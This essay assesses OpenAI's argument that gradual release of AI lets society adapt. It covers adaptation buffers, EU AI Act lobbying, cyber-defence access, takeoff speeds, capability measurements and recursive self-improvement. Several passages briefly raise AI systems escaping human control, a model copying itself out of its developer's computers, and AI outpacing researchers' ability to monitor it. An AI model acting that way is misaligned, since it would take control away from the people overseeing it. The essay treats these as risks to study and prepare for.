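Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that society has limited time to adapt. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains that the cost of building the most capable model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Bernardi and colleagues give the early example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,600 today would cost $1 in two years.

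Toner concludes that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from criminals forever without very invasive surveillance, but can use the time before criminals get it. She calls this time an adaptation buffer, which starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it is widely available.

Suppose tests in January 2027 show that the best models can help a novice attack a power grid, and by January 2029 models that anyone can download can do the same. The buffer is two years. If electricity companies need three years to replace their most vulnerable software, they will be exposed for a year. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the downloadable models and by improving tests so that they give earlier warning. If each added six months, the companies would finish just in time.

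Gradual release may lengthen the buffer by making a danger clear sooner, because people see what a slightly weaker model can do. But it may also shorten the buffer by showing rivals what is possible. Toner approves of the usual arrangement, in which developers keep their newest models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. OpenAI's practice of running its best models on its own computers fits this arrangement.

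She thought in 2025 that one buffer had already started. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Her suggestions included screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. A year later, Zaremba listed similar measures among the OpenAI Foundation's priorities, and the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience as a whole.

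Toner is not confident that buffers will be long enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation will help if AI systems escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals using dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

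Bernardi and colleagues apply their scheme to loss of control of AI, but in their scenario institutions hand decisions to AI one after another, and people can still take some of them back. An AI system that took control suddenly would leave no time for a remedy. Adaptation is therefore a much better answer to scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs than to the risk that made OpenAI treat AGI as a possible existential danger.

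### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a more general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time people know the effects, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Gradual release seems to be a good response to Collingridge's dilemma, because people who use weak versions early can learn about the technology's effects while it is still easy to change. Collingridge favoured small steps, flexible designs and quick learning at low cost, which is close to what Altman recommended in 2023. But Collingridge also wanted people to avoid technologies that don't allow trial and error, and critics might say that AGI is one of these.

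When a technology is released, people learn about it by using it, but their use also makes it hard to change. ChatGPT spread so fast that people began to depend on it almost as soon as they began to learn about it. OpenAI can still change the model quickly, as it did with the sycophantic update, but a government would find it much harder to decide, after seeing the effects, that the public shouldn't have chatbots at all.

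Altman soon had some of the bargaining power that comes with this dependence. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME. Few Europeans would have noticed if OpenAI had left a year earlier. Altman later withdrew the warning.

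### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the launch of ChatGPT. The proposal would give makers of "high-risk" systems strict duties, such as keeping records and making sure people can oversee the system. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, which TIME obtained, they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. So EU lawmakers were discussing systems like OpenAI's before ChatGPT, although GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were already available.

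OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper that September. It wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but conceded that others could use it for high-risk purposes. It opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass as authentic human work, and argued that labelling such content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

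Another of OpenAI's requests fits its case for gradual release better. It wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment. This is reasonable, because a developer can't correct mistakes fast if every correction needs approval. A rule requiring approval might have kept the sycophantic version of ChatGPT in use for weeks in 2025. At a later meeting, on 31 March 2023, an OpenAI employee told officials that "learning by operating", another name for iterative deployment, was very important.

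The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. This version did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it no longer contained the amendment that OpenAI had opposed. It gave developers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data, a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

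The documents show that OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but they don't show how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied along the same lines. They do weaken Altman's argument. Five months after OpenAI privately asked for lighter rules, Altman listed new regulation among the benefits of a gradual transition. A developer that wants society to adapt through law, but also works to make the law lighter, is slowing the adaptation its argument depends on. OpenAI could answer that a badly designed law is worse than a late one. Its request about quick updates supports that answer well, but its attempt to keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk category is less convincing support.

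| Date | Step | Time from the launch of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 19 months before |
| June 2023 | Parliament approves duties for foundation models | 6 months after |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final Act | 1 year after |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 1 year 8 months after |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 years 8 months after |
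| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 3 years 8 months after |

The EU would have had an AI Act without ChatGPT. It might also have had rules for general-purpose models, since lawmakers were already working on them in 2022. But they added the separate category for foundation models late, and ChatGPT very probably made it more urgent. ChatGPT's launch seems to have influenced the text within months. Enforcement took three more years, and in that time AI went from doing programming tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour.

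Most of the duties for general-purpose models govern what developers do with their models, so they aren't adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues use the term. They may still make people safer, but they don't prepare a school or a hospital for a model from a developer that ignores the duties.

### Early access for defenders

Cybersecurity is where OpenAI has done most to use a buffer. In May 2026 it introduced Daybreak, which gives approved organisations access to its models for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive jobs. By September OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

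In late August, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter of a "narrowing window" before AI-assisted attacks put essential public services at severe risk. This window is what Toner calls a buffer. A week later, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders with small budgets, such as water companies, local governments and community banks. *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "the defender's window will not stay open indefinitely".

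The commitment is partly marketing. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* lists training, technical support and partnerships as well as subsidised access, but Help Net Security describes the billion as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use up within six months. Credit can still be useful. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had offered the affected states and utilities help worth up to $1 million, and their teams repaired weaknesses without interrupting the water supply.

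According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four weaknesses in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. In a wider European review of 27 software projects, which used models from OpenAI and others, the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible faults and confirmed that 95 percent were real. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, used the models to help find six weaknesses in MikroTik's router software. It confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, so at least in that case, defenders were catching up with attackers.

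OpenAI released its next model for this work, GPT-6 Cyber, first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, gives OpenAI's count of at least 81 new weaknesses in the Firefox browser and patches for 948 possible faults in the core of the Linux operating system. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per possible fault.

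These repairs are adaptation in the strict sense, because once everyone has installed the patches, an attacker with the same AI model can do less damage. But OpenAI selected most of these examples, and a count of repaired faults doesn't show how many remain. The other common figures are even weaker evidence of adaptation. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month on OpenAI's cyber models, and participants from 40 states came to an OpenAI meeting for utilities, but neither number shows that a network has become safer.

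Daybreak also supports a more restricted kind of release than the launch of ChatGPT, because defenders made progress by getting models, or uses of models, that the public couldn't have. A developer that never sold anything to the public could run the same programme. Defenders can even start work based on a forecast, before anyone has released the dangerous system. Bernardi and colleagues report that by 2024 two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, had invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding weaknesses in software.

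Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use openly published models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI has to give early access to powerful tools to enough defenders to make a difference, without giving it to attackers who pose as defenders when they apply, and it can easily reject real defenders or approve attackers.

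### Schools and young people

Some schools quickly banned ChatGPT after its launch, but students could still use it at home, and a ban doesn't help teachers decide what homework is for when AI can do it.

In 2026, more than three years after the launch, Zaremba wrote that families, schools and policymakers were still trying to decide how and when young people should use AI. He thought they needed much stronger evidence about its effects on learning, development and human connection. The OpenAI Foundation's first aim in this area was to fund independent research.

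Release caused schools to react, and researchers couldn't have studied how teenagers use chatbots before teenagers had them. But the release didn't have to be wide. A developer could have given its model to a few hundred schools for two years and compared their students with students elsewhere. Schools would have had some evidence before almost every student had the product, though those outside the trial would have missed its benefits in the meantime.

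### The economy and OpenAI's proposals

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and it described the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense". This is a problem for the idea that people adapt through experience, because they adapt to what they have used. Someone who has only asked ChatGPT for recipes has learned very little about an agent that can do an accountant's job.

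Five months later, on 6 April 2026, OpenAI published its most detailed proposals for institutions in a 13-page paper. It announced the paper in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), arguing that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as superintelligence approaches. The company called its proposals early and exploratory. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes them.

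Eleven of the ideas concern the economy. OpenAI suggested a public fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI brings, a tax system that relies less on wages, and benefits such as health care and pensions that workers keep when they change jobs. It also proposed support that expands automatically once disruption from AI passes a set level. This addresses the problem of slow legislatures, because lawmakers would agree on the response before they needed it. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, reports that the paper also proposed trials of a 32-hour working week.

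The other nine concern resilience. OpenAI wanted tools to detect and prevent misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, ways for people to check where AI-made content comes from, and a system for companies to report failures and near misses to the authorities. It proposed plans for containing a dangerous or uncontrolled AI system, and an international network of AI institutes to share information about risks and respond to crises. It also foresaw compulsory audits, before and after release, for a small number of highly capable models.

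Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* advised some suspicion of the company's motives, but called OpenAI's paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything public policymakers had produced. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objected that the proposals would build OpenAI more deeply into economic and physical infrastructure while governments paid. Both could be right, since a public fund could still be a good idea even if OpenAI would also profit from the new power lines it asks for.

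The paper is awkward for OpenAI's older argument, though. In the paper, as quoted by Cyber Daily, OpenAI warned that unless policy keeps up with technology, "the institutions and safety nets needed to navigate this transition could fall behind". ChatGPT had been public for more than three years by then. OpenAI could reply that gradual release gave governments time that they failed to use. That may be fair, but the argument for gradual release only works if governments do use that time.

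OpenAI's advice on regulation adds to the difficulty. In November 2025 it described two possible futures. In one, AI develops like earlier technologies, society has a chance to adapt, and ordinary policy works. In the other, superintelligence arrives so fast that society can't adapt in the normal way and typical regulation can't do much either. For AI at roughly the level of that time, OpenAI wanted almost no extra regulation and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. Regulators who follow this advice will get little practice on weak systems, and in the faster future they will face powerful ones that ordinary rules can't handle. Altman argues that developers need to learn on weak systems before strong ones arrive, and the same reasoning applies to regulators.

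### Has release helped society adapt?

The strongest argument for Altman is that without ChatGPT there would be less law and much less awareness of AI. A private demonstration in 2022 would have impressed a few officials, whereas ChatGPT had parliaments, schools and families discussing AI within months, and the people in those debates had used the chatbot themselves. EU lawmakers had been working on the AI Act since 2021, but Parliament didn't approve duties for foundation models until half a year after ChatGPT's launch. If OpenAI had kept its chatbot private until 2026, those debates might have started with a far more capable model.

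The case against OpenAI's argument is that society has adapted after each release, and more slowly than new releases have arrived. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI started Daybreak in 2026 and within months warned that defenders were running out of time. That year, the proposals for jobs and taxes were still just ideas, and the research on children was only beginning.

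These two accounts are compatible, because releasing AI has changed what people pay attention to much faster than it has changed institutions. For Altman's argument to work, people have to turn that attention into laws, patches and safety nets before a capability that can do serious damage becomes cheap to use. They don't have to do so before the next model, since most new models aren't dangerous enough for a delay to matter much. Society probably had enough time to adapt to fake essays and spam, but may not have enough for cyberattacks.

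OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, so that resilience, safety and alignment "can keep pace". In November, according to NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. No existing institution could make that decision for everyone, and setting one up would take years if the EU's experience is typical.

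## Continuous progress and the speed of takeoff

In March 2025, OpenAI explained its belief in gradual release by arguing that AI improves without large jumps. But AI could improve in small steps and still advance too quickly for a parliament to pass a law in time. If governments need years to prepare for each new level of AI, they can benefit from gradual release only if progress is slow enough to give them that time.

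### Jumps, speed and dates

Progress is continuous if each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before. The speed of takeoff depends on how long those steps take, and timelines refer to when AGI arrives. Suppose AI goes from the level of a competent office worker to superintelligence in 50 small improvements. They could take 50 weeks or 50 years and start in 2027 or 2060, and progress would be continuous in every case. OpenAI prefers an early start and a slow takeoff.

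Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but skiing down would still be dangerous. The article reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Progress in the model is continuous, yet the whole change takes about as long as the EU took after ChatGPT's launch to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models.

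The phrase "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and moderate if it lasted months or years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defined it by economic growth instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the world economy's normal rate of about 3 percent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than any previous growth in the world economy, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate.

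In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and that version would already transform the economy. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that an economic test can mislead, because AI could improve steadily but have little effect on total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while nothing else grows. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355 over four years. It more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would be fast, although AI grew at the same rate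 throughout.

### Smooth relative to effort

Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, also relies on continuity, but defines it more carefully. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. They make no assumption about how much progress happens per year. The assumption would still hold if AI systems did most of the research and developers fit ten years' worth of effort and progress into one year.

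Shah and colleagues can also accept a sudden improvement if it doesn't take a model straight from complete failure at a task to reliable success, affects only a narrow skill, and is the kind of event that happens rarely enough for a company to deal with at reasonable cost.

Shah and colleagues had fairly good evidence for the models of the time. Researchers extrapolating over a tenfold increase in computing power had predicted scores on broad tests with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Single tasks were harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90 percent correct, including a set of maths word problems for GPT-3. An error of 20 points is still large for someone deciding which safeguards the next model needs. Shah and colleagues thought iterative deployment could help, because a model's users may discover an ability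 that the company missed.

Safety researchers may be able to keep up with progress that is smooth only relative to effort, because AI could speed up their work too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research. Parliaments, courts and schools can't speed up nearly as much. DeepMind's kind of continuity therefore gives much stronger support to Altman's claim that developers learn from each release than to his claim that society gets time to adjust.

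### OpenAI's change of view and MIRI's reply

In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI said that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it now expected continuous progress instead of a sudden AGI. If progress is continuous, it argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It called ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test", because people who expected a sudden jump thought the release harmed safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

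Continuity makes it more likely that a lesson from one system will apply to the next. But OpenAI's conclusion also requires enough time between systems to learn the lesson, and the lesson's benefit must outweigh the harm from release. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* said the new view suited OpenAI's commercial strategy, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

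The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a reply by a single author. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data, and that this trend can be extremely steep. The author suspected OpenAI of using "continuous" to mean slow and gradual. OpenAI had itself predicted that AI would begin to transform the world within a few years, and that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. If people can predict that events will be insane, the author wrote, "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer."

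This objection is strong against the claim about society, which depends on progress being slow, but weaker against the claim about learning. If DeepMind can predict that its models will be able to copy themselves out of the company's computers a year from now, it can strengthen its security before then, and it plans to work this way. But prediction helps less as progress gets faster, because the same engineers have to prepare for more new dangers at once.

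Mowshowitz doubted that progress had been continuous. Among OpenAI's systems, he thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the Deep Research tool were plausible cases of sudden change, because each may have made new kinds of use possible.

### The measurements

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The task lengths below are METR's estimates, rounded by Understanding AI, and the index scores come from Epoch AI's 2026 tables.

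| Model | Release | Epoch index | METR task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not listed here | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | no figure found |

From o1 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose about 14 points a year, the same rate Epoch AI reported in September 2026 for the previous two years. Epoch AI had earlier found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. So the index's growth sped up once and has been steady since, which is good evidence against large jumps in general ability.

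METR's figures look much more dramatic: the length of the longest task grew 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture on different vertical scales, and that neither really measures capability. If the index rises by 14 points a year while task length doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to about five points. People who disagree about whether progress is steady or explosive may therefore be looking at the same models.

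METR's latest results can't show whether the pace has changed again. In spring 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's task length was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. The true figure could be 17 hours or 60, which would imply very different rates of progress.

The closest thing to a jump is in ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September on the foundation's standard setup. A rise of 62 points in under six months is close to the kind of surprise that Shah and colleagues hoped would be rare, although AI didn't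 go from failure to reliable success in a single step. The rise may partly reflect developers working on this kind of puzzle after the test's release. The Epoch index, which covers many more tests, stayed close to its trend over the same months.

OpenAI's research suggests that a measure can improve smoothly while models' abilities change suddenly. In an essay of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Inc. Russia reports his figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The usual formula can't give a perplexity below 1, so these are presumably on a transformed scale. Once the figure fell below 0.8, models showed qualitatively new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects another wave of new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70,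 but doesn't know what they will be.

If he is right, OpenAI can predict roughly when something new will appear, but engineers can't build a safeguard against it until they know what it is. Even the timing is uncertain. Pachocki acknowledged that some methods, such as training models to reason step by step, make them much more capable without changing their perplexity.

### What a two-year law has to cope with

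If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. METR's long-run trend from 2019 had a doubling time of about seven months, while more recent estimates are closer to four.

| Delay before a law takes effect | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
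| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 38 months | 43-fold | about 720-fold |

Suppose legislators start work on a law when AI can do one-hour tasks, and the law takes effect 24 months later. At the slower rate, AI can by then do 11-hour tasks, which is more than a working day. At the faster rate, it can do 64-hour tasks, or more than a week and a half of full-time work, even though progress is equally continuous in both cases.

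The 38-month delay runs from the European Parliament's vote on the AI Act in June 2023 to the date when the Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models. GPT-4, then about three months old, could do four-minute tasks. By February 2026, six months before enforcement could begin, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, 180 times as long. The actual growth was much closer to the faster rate.

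Some laws keep working as AI becomes able to do longer tasks. A rule that companies must label AI-made images, for example, works just as well when AI can program for a week. A rule based on a list of dangerous abilities is more likely to fail, because the list will be years old when the rule takes effect. Legislators can partly avoid this problem by requiring developers to test each new model for whatever dangers experts consider serious at the time.

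### What the public sees

The public can adapt only to the AI progress it can see. Progress that is gradual inside a laboratory can reach the public as a sudden jump, as it did with ChatGPT.

A constant delay wouldn't cause this problem. If a company released every model exactly a year late, the public would see the same steps in capability that its engineers had seen. If the length of the tasks models could handle doubled every four months, the public's best model would always handle tasks one-eighth as long as the laboratory's best model.

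If OpenAI withholds one model because it is unsafe and later releases its successor, the public has to adjust to two models' worth of progress at once. Altman's promise to withhold unsafe models therefore conflicts to some degree with his aim of letting people adjust in small increments. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by publishing what the withheld model can do, so that people at least know what is coming.

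A gap between a lab's internal and public models can hide a change in the pace of progress, as Anthropic's models show. In November 2026, METR published a report based on Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a single step at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models made that argument untenable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models had finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of about 1.7-fold in its published documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it counted the unreleased models. Customers could read about the acceleration, but they would have seen less of it by using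 Anthropic's public models.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Altman wrote in 2023 that the final stage of the transition might be fast even if it started slowly, because an AGI could accelerate its own development. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Shah and colleagues use a simple model from economics to work out when it would lead to runaway growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research while the supply of computing power, *c*, stays fixed. Then

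d*A*/d*t* = θ *c*^λ *A*^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research effort brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, better software speeds up research enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and progress keeps accelerating. If λ is smaller than β, the proportional rate of improvement falls.

Whether growth runs away therefore depends on the ratio λ/β. In computer chess, which has the best data, researchers estimated it at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model also overestimates growth by leaving out the experiments that AI researchers have to run, but underestimates it by holding computing power fixed. The evidence doesn't settle whether runaway growth would happen, though Shah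 and colleagues think developers should be ready for it.

Even mild acceleration would make it much harder for laws to keep up. If task length takes four months to double at first, and each doubling then takes 10 percent less time than the one before, task length grows about 400-fold in 24 months instead of 64-fold. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. A shortage of something, such as chips or electricity, would stop this before then, but perhaps not soon enough to help a legislature.

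In September 2026 the evidence for acceleration was mixed. Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though it used its own models to rate this. According to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, Pachocki wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's internal research pointed towards recursive self-improvement and possibly another large jump in ability within a few years. But the Epoch index was still rising at its old rate, and the writer Ramez Naam wrote in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that he thought OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

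METR's November report considerably strengthened the case for acceleration. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

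These figures are uncertain, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence because helping one person work faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

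Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Those are good reasons to withhold the details, but outsiders must then rely on METR's judgement. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

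The report covers one company, but there are signs that others are going the same way. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement), as quoted in The Random Archivist's *2027*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Some forecasters quickly moved their predictions earlier. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

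In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. World output has not yet doubled over any four-year period. If AI started doubling it every year before the end of the decade, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling first, and takeoff would probably be fast by his 2018 definition.

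### Altman's view since 2023

In 2023 Altman treated the fast final stage as a later problem, which developers would handle by agreeing to slow down when they reached it. OpenAI's 2025 statement emphasized steady progress and what developers could learn from it. By November 2026, Pachocki had warned in his essay that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace researchers' ability to monitor it. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

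A week later, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduced, he admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him and wrote that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more. He has not said that progress will be discontinuous, but OpenAI now wants developers to stop at certain levels of capability until they can show that their safeguards are adequate. Stopping would be much less necessary if each step were small enough for the lessons from one system to apply to the next.

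## The claim that short timelines make a slower takeoff

In the February 2023 essay, by contrast, Altman gave a reason to hurry. He argued that if AGI came soon, takeoff would probably be slower and therefore safer.

His case for gradual release needed a reason like this, because the benefits of gradual release don't explain how quickly OpenAI released its models. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* pointed out that a developer that mainly wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI instead followed ChatGPT with GPT-4 within four months. A belief that sooner is safer would explain that pace.

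### The two-by-two table

Altman sorted possible futures by when AGI arrives and how quickly AI then goes far beyond human level. The dates below are only examples.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2040 (Altman's choice) | AGI in 2028, superintelligence a month later |
| **Long timelines** | AGI in 2050, superintelligence in 2062 | AGI in 2050, superintelligence a month later |

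Sam Altman wrote that "many of us" considered short timelines and slow takeoff "the safest quadrant". Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* quotes his reasoning that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is existing computing power that is not yet used for AI, so using it all at once would cause a jump in AI capabilities.

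In copies of the essay posted on forums in 2023, this passage comes just before the list of OpenAI's principles. It is missing from a March 2026 copy of OpenAI's page and from the page's text as stored that June, but this doesn't show that OpenAI withdrew the claim. The 2023 copies repeat the passage among the footnotes, which the June text also lacks, so the passage may have been lost with them.

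### Why sooner might mean slower

Altman made the argument in one sentence. Later in 2023, outsiders reconstructed it in several steps, trying to make it as strong as they could.

The first argument for the claim was that short timelines would make coordination easier. In 2023 only a handful of companies were near the frontier, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about AI risk. If AGI came while that was still true, these companies might agree to slow down at the dangerous moment. Altman added in a footnote that building AGI would take so much computing power that the world would know who was doing it.

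Astral Codex Ten's guess at OpenAI's reasoning describes an AI with an IQ of 200, which researchers could study and perhaps get help from, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to control. Researchers would want as much time as possible between the two. If developers have already found the easy software improvements and are using all the chips they can get, they have to build bigger computers to get from the first to the second. That is hard to hide, and it is slow because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to find $1 billion.

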